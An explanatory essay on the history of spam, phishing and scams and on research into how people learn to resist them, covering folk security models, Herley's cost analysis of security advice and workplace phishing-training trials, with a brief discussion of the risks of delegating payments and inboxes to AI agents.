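# How fast people learned to defend against spam, phishing and scams, and what that predicts for AI agents

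## Spam, phishing, scams and AI agents: terms and measures

Spam, phishing and scams reach nearly everyone who has an email address or a phone. Since the 1990s people have learned some defences, such as distrusting strangers who offer to share a fortune. They have also relied on filters, login systems and payment rules, which work whether or not people have learned anything. AI agents, which are newer, are language models that take actions for users, such as browsing, logging in and paying, and they meet many of the deceptive messages the users would otherwise have met. How long the public took to become protected, and by what means, gives some indication of how long users of agents may wait for protection. This comparison requires fixed terms and a measure of learning that separates people's own caution from the protection that filters provide.

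### Spam

Spam means unsolicited messages sent in bulk, usually to sell something. The earliest known case, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd*, dates from 3 May 1978. Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, advertised a new machine over ARPANET, the US government research network that preceded the internet. According to Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, Thuerk and an engineer took the West Coast addresses from the network's printed directory. The mail program accepted only 320 of them, and the rest spilled into the body of the message. The military agency that ran the network complained to Thuerk's boss and circulated a notice calling the advertisement "a flagrant violation" of the rule that reserved ARPANET for government business. Templeton thinks the hostile reaction probably kept spam away for many years.

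Unsolicited advertising returned on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards. On 12 April 1994 two Phoenix lawyers, Canter and Siegel, used a script to advertise their services in the US "green card" lottery on all of its several thousand boards. Their posting popularized the word "spam", which Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* traces through the text-based multiplayer games of the late 1980s to a Monty Python sketch. Users flooded the lawyers' phone lines and mailboxes, and the pair lost every account they had used for the posting. They then published a book on how to make a fortune the same way. Disapproval had been enough to stop an earlier salesman, whose boss took calls from the network's managers, but it didn't deter Canter and Siegel because they didn't need the network's good opinion.

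### Phishing

Phishing is the use of messages or websites to impersonate a trusted party and obtain passwords, data or access. *Early Phishing* (Rekouche, 2011) is a first-hand account of how the practice took off on America Online (AOL), then a fast-growing online service. In 1994 a few teenage hackers, including Rekouche, posed as AOL staff in the chat rooms where the service placed new subscribers. They told people to reply with their current password or be disconnected. Many targets had been online for only a few minutes.

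In January 1995 Rekouche's program AOHell automated phishing. AOL staff usually cut an attacker off in under five minutes, but in that time the software could message 200 to 300 people, and its user only had to press a few buttons. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (2014) dates the first mention of "phishing" on the internet to a hacker newsgroup in January 1996, and the first in the press to March 1997. Rekouche says the word appeared a year before the newsgroup post, in AOHell itself. The press took up the word about two years after the tool was in general circulation. Rekouche also says that AOL gave customers little or no warning for most of 1995.

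### Scams

A scam is a deception that leads the victim to hand over money or something else of value. The categories overlap, so a bulk email that poses as a bank and gets the reader to transfer money is spam, phishing and a scam at once. Deceptive messages differ most in the lure, which is the story used to get a response.

Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum now to release a large one later, is much older than email. In the nineteenth century it usually used the "Spanish Prisoner" story. The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013) describes a typical case from British police files. In 1905 a London shopkeeper, Paul Webb, began receiving letters from someone claiming to be a dying prisoner in Barcelona, with £37,000 in an English bank and a daughter who needed a guardian. A supposed chaplain then sent a will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice before asking for £59. Webb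 went to the police, but a Mrs McAllister in Scotland, who got similar letters, sent £60. In 1910 the police put warnings in post offices across the country, but the letters kept coming.

Scammers also sent fraudulent letters in bulk by post. Brunton's *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam* reports that US postal officials seized 2.3 million such letters arriving at New York's JFK Airport in three months of 1998. Counterfeit postage had made the letters cheap enough to send that a rare success paid for all the failures, and email removed the need for counterfeit stamps.

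### AI agents and delegation

A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to its user. An agent works in a loop. The model reads a web page or message and chooses an action, such as a click or a reply. The surrounding software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it without approval for each step.

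Someone who delegates a purchase to an AI agent gives it a means of payment, a delivery address and often access to a logged-in shop account. The agent also decides which seller to trust, so a shopper who would have been put off by a misspelt web address may never see it.

Delegating an inbox goes further, because the agent reads every incoming message, including those from strangers, and may be able to reply in the user's name. Many services also reset passwords by email, so someone who controls the inbox may also be able to take over the accounts linked to it. What the user has learned about suspicious messages gives no protection when the agent decides how to act, unless the user still checks that step or the agent's developer has built in an equivalent safeguard.

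### What losses are made of

A simple identity separates the things that can change when losses change:

**expected loss = messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who respond × loss per response**

"Recipients" here are the people a message reaches. Suppose scammers send a million messages, filters let 20% through, one recipient in a thousand responds, and each response costs $500. Then 200,000 messages arrive, 200 people respond, and the loss is $100,000. The other rows of the table change one or more terms, and their numbers are also invented.

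| Case | Sent | Delivered | Respond | Loss per response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.1% | $500 | $100,000 |
| People twice as careful, scammers more active and after larger sums | 2,000,000 | 20% | 0.05% | $1,500 | $300,000 |
| Same people, better filter | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.1% | $500 | $25,000 |
| Same people, weaker lure | 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.05% | $500 | $50,000 |

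In the second row, people are half as likely to fall for any given message, but total losses triple because the number of messages doubles and the average loss triples (2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3). In the last two rows, total losses fall even though people haven't learned anything.

The terms also affect one another. If people respond less, a scammer who pays almost nothing per message can send more. A filter that catches only crude messages leaves the convincing ones, so the number of clicks can fall while the click rate (the share of recipients who follow the link) rises.

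"Responding" to a phishing email can mean opening it, clicking on it, entering credentials or reporting it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US research university ran on its own staff between 2016 and 2020, using 192,840 test emails. Recipients opened about 35% of the messages in campaigns that tracked opening. They clicked on 12.5% overall, entered their credentials in 3.0% of cases where the test asked for them, and reported 5.6% as suspicious. Counting clicks therefore gives a response rate about four times as high as counting entered credentials. Staff who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't, so a change in who is on the mailing list can change the average even if nobody's habits change.

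### What people know, what they do and what reaches them

Protection can improve because people know more, because they act differently, or because fewer deceptive messages reach them. Quizzes measure knowledge, and simulated phishing measures behaviour, at least towards the lure the tester chose. Mail providers' records show how many deceptive messages reach people, and users' reports about their inboxes provide weaker evidence of this.

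In an early survey, Pew Research Center's *Spam and Phishing*, measures of knowledge and behaviour moved in different directions. It compared the answers of 1,421 American internet users in January and February 2005 with answers from June 2003. The share who had heard "some" or "a lot" about spam rose only slightly, from 57% to 60%. Behaviour did not improve much either. The share who avoided posting their email address on websites fell from 69% to 64%, while the share who had set up a hard-to-guess address rose from 14% to 19%. The share who said they had bought something from an unsolicited email was nearly unchanged, at 6% compared with 7% in 2003.

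The filtering company MessageLabs reported that spam grew from 40% of all email in 2003 to 73% in 2004. Yet only 28% of people with a personal account said they were getting more spam than a year earlier, and 22% said they were getting less. The share who said spam made being online unpleasant fell from 77% to 67% in a year. Pew Research Center did not settle whether the cause was better filters, more filters or more careful users. Its figures on users' habits suggest that greater care is unlikely to be the main cause, so people were better off in 2005 mostly because software blocked spam.

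Pew also asked about phishing for the first time. About 35% of email users had received a request for personal financial information, and about 2% of those said they had supplied it. The true share was probably higher, because the figure relies on people admitting to something embarrassing.

### Why reported losses are a poor measure of skill

Reported losses are the most quoted statistic in this field, and they have climbed to record levels. They are a flawed measure of how well people resist deception for several reasons, one of which is that few victims report. Shame kept victims of the Spanish Prisoner scam quiet, according to The Appendix, and Brunton adds that victims of the email version may have agreed to something illegal, which gives them another reason not to report.

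The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has tried to account for losses that victims don't report, and its estimates vary widely. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) starts from $12.8 billion in reported losses for 2024. It uses reporting rates from a study that matched customer records in nine fraud cases against complaints. The rates were 2.0% where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% where it was higher. Dividing $154 million of small losses by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion, and dividing $12.6 billion of larger ones by 0.067 gives about $188 billion, for a total near $196 billion. If everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it, the total drops to $31.3 billion. None of the nine cases had an average loss that large, so the evidence on reporting rates is weakest for the losses that make up most of the money.

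Other estimates have the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre by 7.1 because it assumes that 14% of victims report. It acknowledges that some studies put the rate at 4–5%, which would mean a multiplier of 20 to 25. When so few victims report, a small change in the share who do can look like a large change in fraud. If reporting rose from 5% of victims to 6%, recorded losses would grow by a fifth with no additional fraud.

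Large losses also make up most of the total. In 2024, the 13% of people reporting a loss who had lost $10,000 or more accounted for 93% of the money. Among Americans aged 60 and over, reported losses rose fourfold between 2020 and 2024, while the number of reports with any loss rose by 59%. The average loss per reported victim grew about two and a half times, which raised the total more than the growth in victims did. Reports of losses above $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125. We can't tell from these figures whether a typical 70-year-old became easier or harder to fool.

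The share of people reporting fraud who lost money looks like a better measure, since it leaves out the size of the loss. The FTC received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share involving a loss rose from 27% to 38%. For text messages, the FTC's *Top text scams of 2024* (2025) gives a rise from 5% in 2020 to 11% in 2024, as the number of reports fell. Scammers may have become more persuasive, or people who recognize a fake delivery notice may have stopped reporting it, in which case the rise would be a sign of familiarity rather than gullibility. Comparisons by age are ambiguous in the same way. Older adults file far more reports of scams in which they lost no money, and the FTC says they may be better at avoiding losses or just more inclined to report.

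A narrower test of skill would deliver the same lure to comparable people in different years and count how many complete the harmful step. Such data are scarce.

### Learning lag and protective norms

The learning lag is the time from a threat becoming common to most people being protected from it, either by their own habits or by default protections. A default protection works without the user choosing or noticing it, like the spam filters of 2004. The lag can therefore end without people becoming less credulous.

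Its length depends heavily on the start date. For phishing, that could be January 1995, when AOHell appeared; the early 2000s, when, by Rekouche's account, phishers turned to stealing money from people and financial institutions; or 2005, when a third of American email users had seen an attempt. The choice can change the length by up to ten years. The early 2000s fit the definition best, because in 1995 the threat was common only among AOL subscribers.

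A protective norm is a habit most people follow and expect of others, such as never giving a password to a caller. It can do more than a private habit because it also changes how honest businesses behave. Once customers expect that no bank will ask for a password by phone, honest banks have a reason to stop asking, and then the request alone shows that the caller is a fraud. In June 2026 the FTC and other agencies, together with banks and technology companies, scheduled a twelve-day campaign called "Never Ever", an attempt to create such a norm around things that government and businesses will never do. A rule about what a genuine official never asks for still works when swindlers change their story, unlike the police notices of 1910, which described one particular swindle.

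## What people learn from stories, advice and experience

Most people learn rules such as "no bank will ask for your password" outside the classroom, from a friend's story, a news report, an advice page or a mishap of their own. Folk security knowledge is the set of beliefs about online threats that non-experts form this way. They use it to decide which precautions are worth the trouble, and it can be useful even when it is inaccurate.

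### Eight folk models of viruses and hackers

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed 33 American home computer users and sorted their beliefs into eight "folk models", simplified pictures of a threat that people use to decide what to do. Four are about hackers and four are about viruses, a word most interviewees used for any malicious software. People who hold a given model see some standard security advice as sensible and some as wasted effort.

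| Model | What the believer thinks happens | Looks sensible | Looks pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Something harmful gets into the computer, somehow | General caution | Any measure without an obvious purpose |
| Viruses are buggy software | Badly written programs crash the machine, but only if someone installs them | Care with downloads | Antivirus software, for people who install little |
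| Viruses cause mischief | Pranksters write them to annoy people, and the damage shows | Avoiding shady websites, keeping backups | Scanning a computer that seems fine |
| Viruses support crime | Criminals write them to steal information secretly | Regular scans | Backups, since theft leaves the files in place |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | Skilled young people break into random computers to show off | Firewalls, backups | Guarding bank details in particular |
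| Hackers are burglars | Criminals search any computer they can enter for financial data | Firewalls, strong passwords | Backups |
| Hackers go after big fish | Criminals pick rich or important victims | Very little, for an ordinary person | Most home security |
| Hackers are contractors | Young experts steal large databases for criminals | Care over which companies hold one's data | Most home security |

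More realistic beliefs don't reliably produce safer behaviour. People who think of hackers as pranksters are wrong about most attackers' motives, but they expect random break-ins and so have a reason to protect themselves. People who think criminals go after big fish are right about the motive but conclude that nobody would bother with them. Wash illustrated the danger with botnets, which are networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use to send spam or attack other targets. None of the eight models prepares people well for botnets, because their operators want large numbers of ordinary machines and try to keep the owners from noticing.

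The big-fish belief, that criminals look for richer victims, is just as risky with scams. A swindler who can send a million messages for almost nothing doesn't need to choose victims in advance, so the messages may also reach people with modest savings.

In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader asked a large representative sample of US internet users what they thought caused security problems and what precautions they took. Beliefs about the causes differed between demographic groups, so a warning that assumes one view of the attacker will confuse some people.

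### Stories as lessons

Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012), in *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, surveyed 301 students about security stories they had heard from other people. Most had learned lessons informally from family and friends. The stories affected how they thought about security and the decisions they made later. Many students also retold the stories, so one person's bad experience could teach several others.

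Stories are clearly a common way to learn, but the survey can't show how likely a given story is to make a listener more careful. The students judged their own reactions, and a story that someone remembers well enough to describe in a survey probably had more effect than most.

Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Replication*, repeated the student survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education. They confirmed many of the original results, including that certain features of a story make people more likely to learn from it and retell it. Younger and more educated people were less likely to change their thinking after hearing a story. The new stories included all the threats from the 2012 stories, along with new ones such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and data breaches.

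Friends' stories about security leave out much of what a listener needs. In *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, Rader and Wash compared such stories with news articles and web pages of security advice. The stories were mostly about who carries out attacks, while the advice pages focused on how attacks work and the news articles on the consequences. In an earlier comparison, *Computer security information in stories, news articles, and education documents*, Hoban, Rader and colleagues (2014) found that hackers took up 20% of the stories and 24% of the news but only 6% of the educational documents. Someone who worries about hackers because of a cousin's story may therefore read a page about checking links and not realize that it deals with the same danger.

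Who gives the lesson also matters. In an experiment on phishing lessons, facts and advice worked better than no training only when a security expert presented them. Stories were somewhat less effective than expert advice overall, but they worked much better when they came from a peer. In *Folk Security*, Wash (2012) calls stories from friends one of the most overlooked ways of learning and thinks people trying to improve security should use them more. This is hard for a bank or government agency, because its stories don't come from a friend.

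### What experts do differently

If folk knowledge were a good guide, ordinary users and professionals would take roughly the same precautions. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015) tested this in *no one can hack my mind*. In early 2014, they asked 231 people with at least five years' experience in computer security and 294 American non-experts from an online marketplace for small paid tasks to name the three most important things they did to stay safe online.

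| Practice among the top three, 2014 | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Installing updates | 35% | 2% |
| Using unique passwords | 25% | 15% |
| Using a password manager | 12% | 3% |
| Using antivirus software | 7% | 42% |
| Changing passwords often | 2% | 21% |

The non-experts had reasons for these choices. Some worried that an update might contain bugs, and one asked what would happen if the update itself was malicious, which is a sensible worry for anyone who believes viruses come from installing things. Only 18% thought a password manager, which stores a different password for each account, would be very effective. One said a memorized password was safer because nobody can hack a mind, a remark that gave the paper its title. But criminals can still get a memorized password if the person types it into a fake login page or uses it on a site that is later broken into.

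Non-experts, however, already knew the standard advice about phishing. They rated the advice not to enter passwords after following a link in an email 4.82 on average, on a five-point scale of effectiveness. Experts and non-experts also gave similar answers about whether they followed this advice themselves. The large gaps between the two groups were on updates and password managers, which reduce the damage when someone fails to spot an attack.

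Repeat surveys give some idea of how quickly habits change. About four years after the first survey, Busse, Schäfer and Smith, in *Replication*, put the questions to 288 non-experts and 75 mostly European experts and found only minor changes. The changes were much larger by 2024, when Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, surveyed 75 experts and 990 non-experts representative of the US population. The share of non-experts who put antivirus software in their top three had dropped to 17%. About 93% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, on at least one account. Password managers remained less popular, and 44% of non-experts used none, compared with 9% of experts.

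Part of the difference may come from who answered the surveys. Half of the 2014 non-experts were between 25 and 34, compared with 17% in 2024, and the later survey recruited through a different site. The rise of two-factor authentication is also weak evidence of learning, because many services now require it. Ortloff and colleagues think these requirements probably contributed to the rise, along with easier-to-use designs. They also suggest that people mention antivirus software less because it now comes with the operating system and runs without their attention.

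In the same survey, non-experts reported more caution than experts about email. About 82% said they didn't click on links from unknown people, compared with 65% of experts, and 77% said they never entered passwords on sites they reached from an email, compared with 60% of experts. The experts may have good reason to be less cautious, since they often have other protections and can explain the exceptions they make. But a rule about unknown senders doesn't cover a phishing message that seems to come from the reader's bank or employer, so people can follow the rule and still click on the link.

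### More advice than anyone can follow

Official advice could correct these gaps, but there is far too much of it to follow. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) found 374 recommended behaviours in 1,264 documents of online advice. If each behaviour took only ten seconds a day, following them all would take more than an hour a day.

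According to PortSwigger's *Proof that bombarding users with too much*, 1,586 users and 41 professionals rated this advice and found most of it reasonably practical and understandable. The main failing was that nobody had ranked it by importance. Redmiles says in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* that security experts are unable or unwilling to identify the most important behaviours, so users have to choose among hundreds without help.

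Much of the advice is also hard to read. *First steps toward measuring the readability of security advice* applied a standard readability formula to 1,878 documents and found that fewer than a quarter were as easy to read as a popular magazine such as *Reader's Digest*. People with the least education struggle most with it. In a survey of 526 people whose make-up matched the US census, users with more skill and higher socioeconomic status got their advice from different sources than those with fewer resources. This difference may leave disadvantaged people more exposed to attack.

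Earlier research reviewed by Ortloff and colleagues found that users also reject advice when it looks like marketing, seems to threaten their privacy or comes from a source they don't trust. Neither the experts nor the non-experts in their 2024 survey were enthusiastic about using AI for security advice, even though asking a chatbot is an alternative to searching through hundreds of pages.

### Herley's case for ignoring advice

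Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, goes further and argues that users who ignore security advice are often making the right economic decision. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compares what the advice costs everyone with what it could save the few people who would otherwise become victims. If a share *p* of users suffers harm *H* each year, and a piece of advice lowers that share by *Δp*, then the advice is worth following only if

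**yearly cost of the advice per user < Δp × H**

Herley puts the share of users who fall victim to phishing each year at 0.37% and assumes that each victim spends 10 hours, or 600 minutes, sorting out the problem. The average time lost is then 0.0037 × 600, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses carefully enough to spot fake sites might take a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. Even if this prevented every attack, users would spend about 164 times as long checking addresses as they would have lost to phishing.

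Advice that eliminated phishing would be worthwhile only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day. Herley gives the same figure for advice that halves the risk, but by the formula it should be 0.18 seconds.

The comparison is similar in dollars. Herley estimates that Americans lose $60 million a year to phishing, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. That is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If each of those adults spent a minute a day following the advice, it would cost $15.9 billion a year, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage. Adding $96 million for victims' clean-up time brings the total cost of phishing to $156 million, about 1% of the cost of the advice.

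Individual users often don't bear even the 33 cents. US rules limited even a careless customer's liability for an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering it. Several large banks promised to refund everything.

The advice also kept growing as attackers adapted. Phishers first used web addresses made up of numbers, so experts told people to distrust those. Phishers then misspelled company names, for example by replacing the "l" in PayPal with a "1", and later used addresses that began with a real company's full name but belonged to someone else. Users who had learned to look for the company's name now also had to learn where in the address it should appear. Herley recommends improving the advice by ranking it by importance, withdrawing what is out of date and aiming it at the people most at risk.

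### How far the argument reaches

One obvious objection to Herley's argument is that his estimate of phishing losses, $60 million a year, may be too low. In presenting their study of web advice, Redmiles and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Jason Hong, who put the range of estimates for direct US losses at $61 million to $3 billion a year. But even $3 billion would equal the value of only about 11 seconds of each user's time a day, and the advice would have to stop all phishing to save that much. Herley's conclusion about inspecting web addresses therefore holds even if his loss estimate is fifty times too low.

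Herley's argument doesn't carry over so easily to scams as a whole. The FTC estimated that US fraud losses in 2024, including unreported losses, were between $31.3 billion and about $196 billion. At Herley's valuation of users' time, spending a minute a day on security advice would be worthwhile if it prevented about half of the lower figure or 8% of the higher one. More Americans are online now, which raises the total cost somewhat, but the advice could plausibly be worth the time. Herley's users were also protected by refunds for transfers they hadn't authorized, whereas many scam victims send the money themselves.

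Average losses don't show how unevenly the harm falls. Herley's figures imply a direct loss of about $90 per phishing victim, but in the 2024 fraud reports a small minority of victims lost nearly all the money. One person losing their retirement savings is worse than many people each losing a dollar, even if the totals match. People routinely pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so a cautious person could reasonably put more effort into avoiding a ruinous scam than Herley's formula would justify.

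The formula also treats the current number of victims as fixed, although people's caution helps keep it low. If everyone stopped being careful because victims are rare, more people would become victims. The time saved by ignoring one new piece of advice is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if people abandoned all their careful habits.

The calculation is most useful for comparing kinds of advice. Checking every address takes time every day, but a rule never to move money because of a phone call takes almost no effort until such a call comes, and then it may save a lot of money. By Herley's test, a few firm rules about rare and expensive situations are much more worthwhile than constant vigilance.

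### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

People learn best from a harm when they can see it, it comes soon after their mistake, and they can trace it to something they did. The lesson spreads only if they are willing to tell others about it. Spam, phishing and investment scams meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Spam | Phishing | Investment scams |
|---|---|---|---|
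| The harm is visible | Yes, in the inbox | Often only when money or an account disappears | Not while the false profits last |
| It comes soon | At once | Anywhere from minutes to months later | Often after weeks or months |
| The victim can trace it to an act | Partly | Sometimes | With difficulty |
| People retell it | Freely | Often | Seldom, because of shame |

Spam is the easiest to learn about because anyone with an email account sees many examples, and a mistaken click on an advertisement usually does little harm. Herley describes a campaign that sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% had reached inboxes and each had taken two seconds of someone's time, recipients would have lost 1,944 hours in total, but each person would have lost only a moment. People can learn to recognize and delete such messages quickly, but they can't easily learn how to stop them from coming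 because they can't tell which website passed on their address.

Phishing victims get worse feedback. A fake site may pass the victim on to the real one after taking the password, so nothing seems wrong. When money goes missing weeks later, the victim may have forgotten the email or blame the bank. Reusing passwords makes the cause even harder to find, because a password stolen on one site can open an account on another. Herley cites an estimate that each password was used on 3.9 sites on average.

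Good precautions have the opposite problem, because nothing happens when they work. Someone who avoids a fake site never finds out what they would have lost, and people tend to give up precautions that seem inconvenient or of little value. Stories can partly make up for this by describing what happened to someone less careful. Stories about phishing work better when they explain the general trick, because the next message will probably use a different company's name.

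Victims of investment scams can learn the wrong lesson from experience. A fake trading site displays rising profits, and the operator may allow a small withdrawal to make the money seem real. Each apparent success gives the victim a reason to trust the site and put in more. The loss becomes clear only when a large withdrawal fails, and even then the operator may say that the victim must first pay a tax or fee. By then the victim has made many decisions, and it is hard to tell which one was the mistake.

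People are least willing to tell the stories that could warn others. A century ago, victims of the Spanish Prisoner letters kept quiet out of shame, and someone who loses the family's savings today has at least as much reason to do so. Friends are more likely to hear about an obviously fake delivery notice that someone spotted and deleted, so they learn plenty about crude scams but very little about the ones that cost victims the most.

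## What security awareness training changes

Many employers teach their staff about phishing, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. The effect of these lessons is easier to measure than the effect of a friend's story, because an employer can send the same fake phishing email to thousands of people, teach only some of them, and count who clicks. These experiments have become larger and better controlled since the late 2000s, and the measured benefit has shrunk.

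### Annual courses and embedded training

An annual course is a set of videos and quizzes on the employer's training website. The personnel system assigns it to new employees and again each year, and records when they finish. It covers general security as well as phishing, and employees usually take it when they have no suspicious message in front of them.

Embedded training teaches employees when they fall for a simulated phishing email. The employer, or a company it hires, writes the email and sets the mail filter to let it through. An employee who clicks on the link lands on a page that explains the test, points out the clues and gives advice. Some employers show this page only to people who go on to enter a password. Software records each response, and some weeks later the employer sends another test email. The theory is that people learn best from feedback straight after an error, which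 real phishing seldom provides.

Comparing people who got a lesson with people who didn't is misleading, because only those who fail a phishing test get one. People who have clicked once are more likely to click again, so the lesson can look harmful even if it does nothing. In one study, university staff who had clicked on the previous test were 11 percentage points more likely to click than those who hadn't. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimated that the earlier click and its lesson together caused only 1.4 to 7.1 points of that gap. A randomized trial avoids the problem by choosing who will see lessons before anyone has clicked.

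### Early promise

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed PhishGuru, an early embedded training system, in the late 2000s. In laboratory studies, students imagined how they would handle messages in an inbox. According to slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory, students who got embedded lessons made better decisions than those who got ordinary security notices. They were no more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing, and they still remembered what they had learned after a week.

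Kumaraguru (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training*, tested training at a Portuguese internet provider because laboratory studies can't fully reproduce a working day. The University of Waterloo's *Phishing Study Design Handout* gives the schedule. On the first day, two groups received a fake phishing email, with a lesson for anyone who clicked. Two days later and again after a week, these groups and a third that got no lessons received a test email. The trained groups did significantly better on the second email than on the first, and about as well on the third as on the second. But this result compares employees with their own earlier performance, so an easier second email could explain some of the improvement.

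The group's next study, *School of Phish*, had 515 participants. They still retained what they had learned 28 days later, and a second lesson helped further. None of these studies could show whether the benefit would last for several months among busy employees who hadn't volunteered to learn.

### Larger trials in workplaces

Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, tested embedded training on 1,359 employees of an organization in Washington, DC. They sent three fake phishing emails in 2011, roughly three to four months apart. Employees who clicked saw either one of four differently worded lessons or, in the control group, a short notice that they had fallen for a fake email. About 60% of employees clicked on the first email. Among them, 34% of those shown a lesson clicked on the second email, compared with 36% of those shown only the notice. The lesson's wording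 made no difference.

Few people seem to have read the lesson. It took more than a minute to read in full, but in the third round the typical employee had it open for about half a minute. Some thought it was part of the attack and closed it at once. About 11% of employees clicked on all three emails and 22% on none, regardless of what they had seen. The control group also got a notice of its mistake, so the trial shows only that the lesson added nothing to the notice, which may have helped both groups.

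*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months from July 2019. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, but they didn't have to read it. The other half, the control group, were told nothing. The group shown the training page went on to do worse, with 2,730 dangerous actions (4.6% of emails sent) compared with 2,155 (3.7%) in the control group.

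The training page may have made people feel too safe. Among employees who said in a later questionnaire that they remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees sent the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

A warning above the message helped far more than the page. In the same experiment, employees who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, while an equally large group that saw none clicked 3,964 times, a 64% reduction. Some employees may have worked out that a warning meant a test, because the company put these warnings only on its own test emails. The reduction is still far larger than the benefit of lessons in any of the controlled workplace trials.

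### Lessons or reminders

A lesson also reminds people that phishing exists, and the reminder may be the useful part. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the lesson's content in a six-week trial with 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Each employee received three fake emails. Some saw a lesson as soon as they entered a password, and others got a link to it the next morning. A third group got no lesson after a first failure, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. The control group was told nothing.

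| Among employees who failed at least one test | Clicked on all three emails | Entered a password all three times |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson or email | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next day | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Warning email copied to the manager | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The warning email worked at least as well as the immediate lesson, so Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the content. Their interviews support this. Almost none of the employees who failed repeatedly had gone through the training material, and the few who had gone through it said they already knew it. They blamed their mistakes on being in a hurry and the volume of email. Non-experts in Ion and colleagues' 2014 survey also knew the standard advice about links, so a lack of knowledge probably isn't the main problem.

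However, the conclusion rests on small numbers. The 7.9% in the control group is about ten people, and the 0.7% in the immediate-lesson group is one. The email also contained a threat and involved the boss, and either may have mattered more than the reminder. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder by itself. Requiring people who had failed twice to complete the training brought no measurable improvement.

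### The San Diego hospital trial

The most detailed trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of fake emails to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. Those who clicked on a link saw one of the following:

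- **Control:** an error page that didn't mention phishing
- **Generic static:** a page of general advice
- **Generic interactive:** questions and answers about an example of a phishing email
- **Contextual static:** a page of advice that marked the clues in the email they had just clicked on
- **Contextual interactive:** questions and answers about that same email

The hospital also varied the order of the lures within each group, so that differences between lures wouldn't be mistaken for effects of training. Any click on the link counted as a failure. The table gives the failure rates for eight of the ten lures, with the lowest and highest rates among the four trained groups.

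| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

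Averaged over all ten lures, trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks per email in an organization of 1,000 people. After adjusting for the lure and other factors, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval, 5% to 14%). The benefit is probably real, but the choice of lure mattered much more. About 31% of all recipients fell for the vacation policy email, while less than 2% fell for the two least effective lures. The control group got neither a lesson nor a clear reminder, so the reminder may explain more of the 1.7-point difference than the lesson's content does.

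Many employees who passed early tests failed later ones. About 10% clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. Embedded training doesn't reach these people until they click, and an attacker may need only one of them to do so.

Employees who did get a lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason.

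The hospital also required an annual security course. Employees had joined at different times of year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished the course with people who had taken it many months earlier. They found no relationship between the time since the course and the chance of failing. Even employees who were overdue to repeat it failed about as often as those who had finished it in the past month. The comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit from taking the course once, but it provides no evidence that retaking it each year helps.

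### Whether interactive lessons work better

One result from the hospital looks more encouraging. In the two interactive groups, employees who had completed at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had seen lessons but never completed one. If the lessons caused this difference, getting everyone to finish them could reduce failures by a modest but useful amount.

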